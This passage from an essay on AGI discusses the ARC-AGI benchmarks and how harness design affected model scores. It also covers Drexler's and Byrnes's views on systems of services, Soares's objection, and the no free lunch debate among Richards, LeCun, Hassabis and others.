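People find the grids fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks and between them solved every task. At least two members of the public, without training, solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from March 2025. Between two and ten people attempted each of those tasks, so a typical person might not solve them all. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds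 on one from the second.

Programs did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Test-time training raised the competition record on the first version of the test to 53.5% in 2024. The foundation credits the next advance to OpenAI's o1 and o3, early reasoning models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

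AI systems went from failing ARC-AGI-2 to scoring highly on it in about a year. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reported "common and complete failure" on the test by every major laboratory's reasoning systems, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. By December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and the company Poetiq had reached 54% with a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5.

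It is uncertain how much of this rise came from adaptivity. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, intentionally or not, had trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles. A model can generate new tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few grid puzzles will be very unfamiliar to it. As evidence, the paper cites a passage of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly took 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC's data files use this colour code, but the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model must have seen the format in training, so the puzzles were no longer reliably new, though this does not prove that it had practised enough to solve them without adapting.

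### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned so far.

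The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for tests run by the organisers, and 55 private ones for competitions.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Private reasoning does not count as action, so a system can think as long as it likes between moves. For a completed level, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula

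(human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>,

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it gets (10 ÷ 100)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01, or 1%. Later levels have more weight. This is a simpler measure than Chollet's formula, because it counts the experience a player gathers during the game and leaves out everything the player brought to it.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. Someone who needed 40% more actions than that on every level would score (1 ÷ 1.4)<sup>2</sup>, or 51%. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean the average person scores 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

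The best score at the launch was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. EconoTimes still gave both figures at the end of October 2026.

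In its September analysis, ARC Prize compared Astra with the median player who completed each level, rather than the second-best. If the scoring changed in the same way, the easier baseline would explain some of the rise, but not much. If the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, a system's score on a level would rise at most fourfold, which would have raised the spring score of 0.50% to no more than 2%.

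### Why Astra has two scores

A language model only produces text, so to play a game it needs software, called a harness, that connects it to the game. The harness passes the model each new screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the game so far the model can still see. Some harnesses also provide tools, such as a place to run code. The same model can perform very differently in two harnesses.

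OpenAI had encountered this in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, a process it calls compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's tests of Astra two months later support it.

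ARC Prize obtained Astra's lower score with its Standard harness, in which any company's model can carry forward only the notes it saves. It obtained the higher score with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at each setting of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

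| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the top row. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain presumably came mostly from a better record of the game. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

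The Standard harness puts a model in much the same position as Drexler's expert would be in if she lost her memory after every move and had only a notebook to go by. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with this handicap. Human players don't have it, since they remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard score is the better guide for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, given how human memory works.

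### Where the adaptivity lies

The title of TNW's article suggests that the harness deserves the credit for the 99.9% score, which would be right if the harness contained the solutions, as some do. ARC Prize and Duke University tested Opus 4.6 in a harness that people had designed by hand for a particular game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in, which scored 95.3% on the public games. In both cases, people had adapted to the games and the software stored the result.

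The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. Chollet applies the same standard in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings available to every customer. The Provider Adapter only keeps the model's own earlier work available to it, so the people who wrote the adapter did not work out the rules of the games.

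Memory alone does not explain the result either. OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2% on the public games when the foundation tried it in May. Keeping a record helps only a model that can draw the right conclusions from it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in the company's own general-purpose harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If that claim holds up, Astra is not the only model held back mainly by its memory.

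Astra's notes in the Standard harness show some of the learning directly. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, which control moved what, and the order in which steps had to be done. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. Those programs were outside the model, like the hand-made strategies in the Duke test, but Astra wrote them during play, for a game nobody had explained to it. Who did the learning, and when, matters more for adaptivity than whether the result is stored in parameters, notes or code.

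Yet some of that learning may have happened before release. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format of the games was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar ones. The Decoder describes a check of Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of that type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Without a similar check on Astra, it is hard to tell how much of its 99.9% came from learning the games rather than from earlier practice on similar ones.

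Astra needed little experience within each game. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $18 for each game they completed.

All of this is evidence about in-context learning. The designers intended each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Patel's objection was about what a system has learned after months in a job, but a model could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and retain nothing from the games the next day.

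## Whether a system that designs houses and obtains permits is general

The client, her engineer and the neighbour all judged the house system from outside. They had seen one house, one permit and some letters, and several very different machines could have produced those. Suppose it was one of these five:

- The one-town program draws houses that comply with a single town's building code. A clerk has to send in the drawings.
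- The fixed set consists of four separate systems, for drawings, structural calculations, forms and letters to officials. Its makers wrote a script that passes the work from one to the next in the same order every time.
- The growing set has the same four systems plus a builder, a service that makes a new component when a task arrives that none of the others can do.
- The single learner is one system. When somebody sends it to an unfamiliar town or gives it an unfamiliar trade, it finds out what it needs to know and learns it on the job.
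- The talker discusses houses fluently but cannot get one approved.

The three criteria judge them as follows.

| Version | Human-like conversation | Range of tasks | Learning new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-town program | No | No | No |
| Fixed set | No | Contested | No |
| Growing set | No, unless it builds a component for it | Contested | Contested |
| Single learner | Contested | Contested | Yes |
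| Talker | Contested | No | No |

The range of the fixed set depends on how one counts. The client counts four kinds of work, because she would otherwise have hired four people. A critic counts one, because all four serve to get a house approved and the component that writes to the permit office might write a poor letter of condolence. Listing staircases, drains and snow loads separately could give sixty. Dividing the work more finely makes any system look more general without changing it. Still, the fixed set would fail every published definition based on range, because a few trades are far from "most" cognitive tasks or "most" paid work.

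Whether the single learner meets the range criterion depends on when it is judged. It can do very little on its first morning in a new trade, so it fails if judged on its current abilities, but it might pass three months later. The growing set raises the same difficulty, because its range depends on what it has built so far.

The talker fails the conversation criterion if it can discuss only houses, because a judge could expose it by asking about another subject, such as football. If it can discuss anything, it passes even though it hasn't obtained a permit for the client. The single learner has to write to officials well enough to get useful answers, but it could do that and still fail the criterion because it sounds like a machine.

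The remaining dispute is whether the growing set of components learns. The set can do more each year, although none of its four original components ever improves.

### Drexler's services

Drexler would count the growing set as general if its builder could cope with a wide enough variety of tasks. He regards general AI as an open-ended service that provides new AI services by developing the capabilities they need, because he sees the ability to learn as a capability like any other. With people, we treat learning to program and programming a machine as different in kind, because learning changes something hidden inside the skull and programming changes something outside it. He argues that this difference need not exist in a computer system, where developing a capability means making a system that has it, and the maker need not change. For example, if the builder makes a component that reads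 flood maps, the set can do something new, although the builder and the four old components are unchanged.

His sketch of an AI design service looks a lot like the house system. The top layer turns the client's remarks and sketches into an informal description. The next layer translates between that description and formal specifications, so that client and system can refine the aims together. The core proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the aims and constraints, and tries again. It keeps good designs in a shared library. Separate services develop and upgrade the components, drawing on experience with finished products.

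Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in the same general way, and that a single system would have to do all the same jobs internally. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes. He gives the example of a 2017 translation program that looked like a single system to its users. Inside it, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The networks all started with the same structure but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. The single learner might look just as divided inside, so the number of parts is a poor guide to whether a system is general.

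A set of services also needs a way to send each task to the right service. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, and the gaps between regions are tasks for which nobody has developed a service yet. A program can represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, called a vector, and send each task to the service whose vector is most similar to its own.

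The commonest measure of likeness is cosine similarity. One scales each vector so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and adds the products. In an invented example with three numbers per vector, the task of drawing a garage is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the house-drawing service is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the letter-writing service is (0, 0, 1). The garage and the drawing service have a similarity of

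0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96,

while the garage and the letter-writing service have a similarity of 0, so the program sends the garage to the drawing service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler cites a search method that could find the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds.

If no service is close enough, the task goes to the builder, a service that trains new services. Drexler treats the builder as another tile, which covers much of the space of tasks but is slow and has "first-use costs" in data and computing. He imagines that when the builder failed, AI research systems, which are broader and need even more of both, would search for new designs and training methods. The set could cover almost every task even if each tile were small. He concludes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services is already general AI, and that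 it differs from the familiar picture mainly in having no single agent at the centre. By this standard, the fixed set is not general AI because nothing in it can extend it.

Matching tasks to services is the easy part. Knowing that a garage resembles a house does not help to build a component for a trade that resembles nothing in the library. Drexler describes what the deeper layers would have to do, but in 2019 they were largely a projection from research on automating parts of AI development. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. This doubt is less convincing now that one language model covers contract law, translation and programming. But the definition does not depend on it, because a set of services that could take on any new trade would be just as general even if a single system could do the same.

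### Byrnes's two pictures

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes (2022) starts from the single learner and comes to agree with Drexler about the growing set. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, had said in a podcast interview that no one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. He drew on the no free lunch theorem but did not claim that it settles the matter for the tasks people care about.

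Byrnes suspected that Richards was picturing a fancier version of a GPT language model or AlphaFold, a system that does what its makers trained it to do. Byrnes was picturing an AI as general as a very competent human. If somebody asks such an AI to fold proteins and it doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, it reads papers and textbooks and starts inventing it.

Byrnes then rewrites Richards's list so that each item begins with "building a system for". Working out what kind of system would do a job, and then building it, takes much the same skills whatever the job is, even for jobs as different as folding proteins and directing traffic. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine the young John von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of the twentieth century, with the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and thirty years. Byrnes doesn't know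 whether von Neumann could build a first-rate system for folding proteins, but he finds it hardly outlandish to expect so. He says the same of a robot traffic guard and of a materials factory, given money to hire people.

This thought experiment is about an exceptional man, so it shows at most that one kind of mind might manage all these jobs. It also allows thirty years for each job, so von Neumann would have finished only one or two. Byrnes expects that an AI could eventually think a hundred times faster, which would shorten thirty years to about sixteen weeks if thinking were all that took time. But much of the thirty years would go on laboratory work and construction, and faster thinking would not shorten the wait for a permit office to reply.

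Richards had raised the possibility of a set of specialists. A society is good at both art and science because it can call on different people for each, and he wondered to what extent an AI organised like that would count as an AGI. Byrnes's answer is an emphatic yes. His prototype of AGI is an AI that can call on tools and other AIs as the situation demands, and can find or build more when those are not enough. If his artificial von Neumann could not write advertising copy, it could train another AI to be like David Ogilvy, the advertising executive, and ask it for help. The growing set of specialists would meet this description if its builder could work out for itself what to build, while the fixed set belongs with AlphaFold in Byrnes's other picture.

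The single learner and the growing set may be hard to tell apart in practice. GPT-6 Astra is a single model, but it wrote a maze solver while playing one of ARC Prize's games, which is the sort of thing the builder does. A house-designing model that wrote its own program for checking drains, and kept it for the next client, could reasonably be called either a single learner or a growing set.

Byrnes restated his contrast in 2024, in *"Artificial General Intelligence": an extremely brief FAQ*, with the example of an AI that receives some seed capital and founds a company as skilfully as the best human chief executive who works only remotely. One commenter doubted that the two pictures were distinct, arguing that today's models would gradually come to fit the second if they were given longer contexts, more kinds of input, a robot body and better reasoning. Byrnes had never claimed a sharp line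 between the two, and a gradual route from one to the other does not make them the same. But if the route is gradual, asking how much the growing set still depends on its makers is more useful than asking which picture it belongs in.

### Soares's objection

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares doubts that anyone can avoid building a general system by dividing the work among services. He expects that either the services will miss "the heart of intelligence" and won't matter much, or one of them will contain enough AGI to bring back the whole problem that the division was supposed to avoid. He addressed this objection to an imaginary Drexler while reviewing proposals for making powerful AI safe, and he warned readers that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals.

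The fixed set illustrates the first outcome. In the growing set, the builder may itself be general. Suppose a mountain town refuses the set a permit because the drawings ignore avalanches. Something has to understand the refusal, find out how engineers calculate the force of an avalanche, decide what data to train a new component on, and judge when that component is good enough to trust. If the builder can do all that for avalanches, and the equivalent for any other trade, then it is general by itself and the four original components are its tools.

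Even if Soares is right about the builder, the growing set can still be called general, because one of its parts, the builder, is general. His objection is a problem only for people who hope to get general ability from narrow parts alone.

Defenders of the services view have two replies. First, the view allows the parts to be highly intelligent, so finding a very capable one does not contradict it. Drexler writes throughout of services that perform at a superintelligent level. Second, the ability to develop new services need not belong to a single part. Drexler divides AI development into subtasks, such as choosing an algorithm or recommending a network design, and expects different services to handle them. He describes the general capacity as "a pool of functionality" and denies that it is a thing or an agent. In the mountain town, the work might be divided among services that could not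 individually found a company. One might interpret the refusal, another might search the engineering literature, and others might train the new component and try to make it fail.

The second reply works well once it is clear what the set has to build. It is less persuasive about the earlier step, when a permit has been refused and nobody has identified the kind of problem. If a person has to read the letter and identify avalanches as the problem, the set needs people for every new kind of task and is less general than it looked. If a coordinating service can identify problems that nobody listed in advance, that service begins to look like the general system Soares predicted.

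How capable the coordinator has to be depends on how much tasks differ from one another. *general intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the website LessWrong, describes this difference as how much one would have to change the design of a machine that does one task to get a machine that does another. A design for driving red cars needs hardly any change to drive blue ones, but a design for playing tic-tac-toe is little help in designing a machine to classify pictures of cats. If most trades differ about as much as driving red and blue cars, a simple coordinator with a few standard methods can handle many of them, but if they differ as much as playing tic-tac-toe and classifying cat pictures, either the coordinator must be very capable or the makers will have to keep stepping in.

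The disagreement is partly factual, and someone with access to the set of services could investigate it. They could replace one service at a time with a cruder version, then give the set an unfamiliar task. If only one replacement made the set fail, that would be good evidence that Soares was right about where the generality lay. If several replacements each made the set perform slightly worse, Drexler's description would fit better.

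### Where the system ends

Whether the growing set is general also depends on what one includes in it. Without the builder, it is just the fixed set. Even the one-town program is general if one includes its makers' employees, because they could write a program for another town or for a different task, such as planning bus timetables. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue was general in 1997 if one counts IBM's engineers as part of it.

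Hardly anyone would count a system and its staff together as general AI, since the general intelligence in that combination belongs to the people. But it is easy to credit the system with the staff's work without noticing. A company might advertise that its house system "now covers 300 towns", and a customer might imagine that the system learned each town's building code, when staff had collected the files and corrected the errors for each town. By Voss's standard, an automatic process that gathers the files and retrains a component can count as part of the system, but employees who do this by hand cannot.

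One can also draw the boundary too tightly. If the single learner bought the structural software that every engineering firm uses, excluding that software would be too strict, because nobody thinks less of a human engineer for using it. It would be different if the makers heard about a difficult bridge and wrote a special program for it. Both programs come from outside, but in writing the second, the makers would have done part of the work of adapting to the task. Chollet draws a similar line when he judges harnesses.

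A workable rule is to set the system's boundary before anyone knows the next task. Everything inside the boundary at that point counts as part of the system, as does anything the system later makes or obtains for itself on terms open to everyone. Any help that people give it for that task counts against it. Two testers might still disagree about whether to include the builder, but they would be measuring different systems, and each could be right about the one they measured.

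### What each new task costs

One could use Drexler's idea of first-use costs to compare the five versions without first agreeing on what "general" means. For each new task, one would record how much human work, data and time the system needs before it does the task to a fixed standard. For a new town, the standard might be that the permit office approves 19 out of 20 applications on the first attempt.

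The two new tasks in the table below are working with a neighbouring town's building code and planning bus timetables. The figures are invented. The hours are of human work, and the files and records are the examples that the system or its makers need.

| Version | Neighbouring town | Bus timetables |
|---|---|---|
| One-town program | 400 hours, 3,000 files, 90 days | 6,000 hours, 50,000 records, 500 days |
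| Fixed set | 150 hours, 1,000 files, 40 days | 6,000 hours, 50,000 records, 500 days |
| Growing set | 5 hours, 500 files, 4 days | 40 hours, 20,000 records, 20 days |
| Single learner | 1 hour, 20 files, 6 days | 10 hours, 200 records, 30 days |
| Talker | 1,500 hours, 4,000 files, 150 days | 6,000 hours, 50,000 records, 500 days |

The fixed set takes less work to adapt than the one-town program when the new task is close to the old one, because its makers can keep the structural calculations and most of the letters. It has no advantage for bus timetables, because none of its components is useful there and its makers have to start from nothing, as they would with the one-town program. A tester who tried only neighbouring towns would therefore overrate the fixed set. The growing set and the single learner also need more help with bus timetables than with the next town, but far less than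 the other two systems.

The range and learning criteria can both be described in terms of how much extra work it takes to get a system to do a task. The range criterion counts the tasks that take no extra work because the system can already do them, while the learning criterion measures how quickly the work increases for other tasks. A system that converses well but can do little else would need a lot of extra work for almost every task.

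It is tempting to turn the three figures into a single price. If an hour of work costs £50, a file £5 and a day's delay £100, the neighbouring town costs

growing set: 5 × £50 + 500 × £5 + 4 × £100 = £3,150

single learner: 1 × £50 + 20 × £5 + 6 × £100 = £750.

But if the town publishes its old files free of charge and a day's delay costs the client £1,000, the growing set costs £4,250 and the single learner £6,050, so the order reverses. It is therefore better to report the three figures separately and let users apply their own prices.

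Recording how much human help a system needs to repeat a task, as well as to do it the first time, would show whether its learning lasted. The growing set keeps the component it builds for the new town, so its five hours of human work, spread over 200 houses, come to a minute and a half per house. A single learner that forgot everything between clients would need an hour of help for every house, or 200 hours in all. If it kept good notes, it might need that hour only once.

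This measure requires only timesheets and file counts, so it is much easier to apply than Chollet's formula, but it doesn't account for what a system already knew. A fixed set trained on every town's building code would seem to adapt to each new town. Testers can limit this problem by choosing the new trades themselves after the makers hand over the system. The measure also leaves out computing, which Drexler includes among his first-use costs. Testers could add it as a fourth figure.

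It is natural to compare the system with a competent person new to the job, since no figure in the table marks the point at which a system becomes general. That person also needs a colleague's time, some old files to study and a few weeks or months. A system that could learn a wide range of unfamiliar trades with no more help than that would fit Byrnes's second picture, whether it was one model or a hundred services. If it could do this only for house design in new towns, it would be an adaptable house designer.

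The client and the engineer could start with something much simpler than buses by asking the makers what happened the last time the system moved to a new town, including who worked on the move, for how long, and how many old permits they had to collect first.

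## Whether any intelligence, including the human kind, is general

Some researchers think no intelligence is general, including the human kind. The mathematical case for this view usually starts from the no free lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

### The theorem in its smallest form

Suppose a permit office has ruled on three drawings, A, B and C. A program is given the rulings on A and B and has to predict the one on C. Each ruling is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of rulings. One program, the follower, predicts that C will get the same ruling as A and B if those agree, and predicts yes if they don't. Another, the contrarian, always makes the opposite prediction.

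| Rulings on A, B and C | Follower's prediction for C | Contrarian's prediction for C | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | yes | no | Follower |
| yes, yes, no | yes | no | Contrarian |
| yes, no, yes | yes | no | Follower |
| yes, no, no | yes | no | Contrarian |
| no, yes, yes | yes | no | Follower |
| no, yes, no | yes | no | Contrarian |
| no, no, yes | no | yes | Contrarian |
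| no, no, no | no | yes | Follower |

Each program is right in four of the eight cases, as any other rule would be. The eight cases form four pairs whose members differ only in the ruling on C. A rule gets the same information for both members of a pair, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right in exactly one.

This result depends on the strange assumption that all eight cases are equally likely, which means the rulings on A and B are no guide to the ruling on C. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. On the same assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, endorse an older criticism that this amounts to assuming a universe in which nobody can learn anything, and so all learners do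 equally well there.

Now suppose that the office is fairly consistent. It approves all three drawings 35% of the time, refuses all three 35% of the time, and produces each of the other six cases 5% of the time. The follower is then right with a probability of

0.35 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.8,

and the contrarian with a probability of only 0.2. But if the 35% cases were "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes", the contrarian would be right 80% of the time. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems in the 1990s, stresses this point. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he never claimed real problems are all equally likely, and that the assumption is a tool for proving other things. He adds that showing they are not equally likely does nothing by itself to justify a particular method. A method does well if it suits the problems that actually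 occur, and its defender has to argue that it does.

A weaker version of the theorem needs no assumption about likelihoods. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, every mechanical rule for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For any program that predicts the next item in an endless series of yeses and noes, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting series is completely regular, since a program produces it, but the first program gets every item wrong. A rival with the second program built in would get every item right. So no single program can learn everything that some program could learn.

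### Richards's argument and Byrnes's replies

Blake Richards used the theorem in the 2022 interview that prompted Byrnes's essay. *Response to Blake Richards* quotes his argument that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all tasks, so each must be good at some things and bad at others, or else "just mediocre at everything". He concludes that if AGI means a system that is literally good at anything, there is a mathematical proof that it cannot exist.

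Richards then limits the argument. The proof covers all possible tasks, including some "really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. He has no proof about the tasks people care about, but he suspects that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of them, though not all. Its designers would have to choose which tasks to favor. He allows that this range could be as broad as a human's, since humans show that this much generality is possible, and he doesn't rule out a system somewhat more general than people.

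That concession grants most of what believers in general AI want, because most published definitions of AGI require no more than the human range. Richards still doubts that one system could fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about your grandmother. He may be right, but the theorem doesn't support his doubt, because it doesn't determine which tasks a system must do badly. Failures in cases that seldom occur offset the follower's 80% success rate. Similarly, a system could be excellent at everything on Richards's list and fail only at problems nobody will ever pose. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with performance curves for general-purpose and specialised methods, all with the same area beneath them. The areas are equal only because the curves cover every possible problem, and almost none of those problems matter to anyone.

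Byrnes first replies that the "general" in AGI means "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. The first sense allows exceptions, so a wet week doesn't make the remark about Boston false, whereas a single exception would invalidate the proof. Ordinary usage supports this reading, since we call doctors general practitioners even though they can't treat every disease.

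Byrnes's second reply concerns building systems for the jobs on Richards's list. He calls the jobs themselves downstream skills, which he grants have nothing in common, and building systems for them an upstream skill, which is much the same for all of them. He suggests asking any successful start-up founder to list everything they have had to figure out.

However, the theorem also applies to the upstream skill. Wolpert points out that a scientist who follows a fixed procedure for choosing between learning methods is, mathematically, another learning method. His example is the usual procedure of testing the methods on data they haven't seen and picking the best. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the worst would work just as well. No scientist would do that, and Wolpert takes this to mean that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. Byrnes's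 AI would also need such assumptions, for instance that an experiment that worked last year will work again.

But those assumptions are useful for proteins, traffic and factories, which is why the upstream skill can be much broader than the downstream ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a modest version of this in everyday machine learning. Many standard methods require both data and a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem. The same method can work with a model of proteins or a model of traffic. Normally a person supplies the model. Byrnes's AI would have to come up with it by reading and experimenting, and only trials in many fields could establish how well a machine can do that.

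### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. At chess, he said, "We suck", because we lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his view that we don't notice how specialised we are because we are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many we cannot imagine.

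Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general", though he accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He argued that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure a program can describe. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

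The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this answer. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody calls it generally intelligent, because somebody else has to write its programs. Hassabis's claim about learning is more ambitious, but it fails for any single learning program, since one can always construct a series that contradicts each of its predictions. He may have meant only that for each task there is some setting of the brain or the model that would do it, which leaves open how the system would find that setting. Unlimited data also makes many problems too easy to test intelligence, since anyone who has already seen the rulings on A, B and C can look up the answer.

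Hassabis's point about chess is much better. LeCun is right that people play chess badly by a machine's standards, but chess is only one task. Deep Blue could not have learned draughts, whereas the champion it beat had also learned to talk, read and find his way around a city. Other people with brains like his had built Deep Blue. If generality means doing a wide range of tasks or learning new ones, losing to a chess machine at chess is not evidence that people lack it.

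The two men disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, both denied that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it.

### The proposal to replace AGI

In February 2026, LeCun and three other researchers published a longer case against AGI as a concept and a goal, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They examine two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many sorts of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They reply that even human specialists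 are often good only by human standards. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but writing a program that plays far better than he does isn't particularly difficult.

They attribute this to evolution, which made people good at what mattered for survival. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In reply to Hassabis, and to Elon Musk, who had sided with him, they argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, it has finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

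It is easy to confirm that the sliver is tiny. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a drawing, there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible drawings, or about a million. A complete policy for the permit office has to approve or refuse each of them, so the number of possible policies is

2<sup>1,048,576</sup>,

which has more than 315,000 digits. But nearly all of these policies are patternless, like the results of a million coin tosses, and the only way to get such a policy right is to be told every ruling. No animal or computer could learn it from a sample. The count therefore gives no reason to call people specialised in comparison with anything else. If "general" meant being able to learn all of these policies, the word would apply to nothing, and we would need another one for the difference between Carlsen and a chess program.

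Goldfeder and colleagues would be happy to give up the word "general". They require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the well-known definitions of AGI all fail. They call the definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because both treat human abilities as general. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could be highly capable in every computable environment, and they say the same of the definition from Morris and colleagues. They think nobody could assess OpenAI's definition, since testers would have to keep adding tasks forever.

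The charge of inconsistency works only if "general" means "universal", and both Byrnes and Hassabis had rejected that reading. The charge of infeasibility rests partly on the no free lunch theorem and partly on an argument about resources: a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The second is a good argument against preparing for every task in advance, but it does not apply to a system that learns tasks as they arise, because such a system uses no energy on tasks that never arise. It is also unfair to Legg and Hutter, whose formula gives every agent a score, however limited the agent, without requiring a high one.

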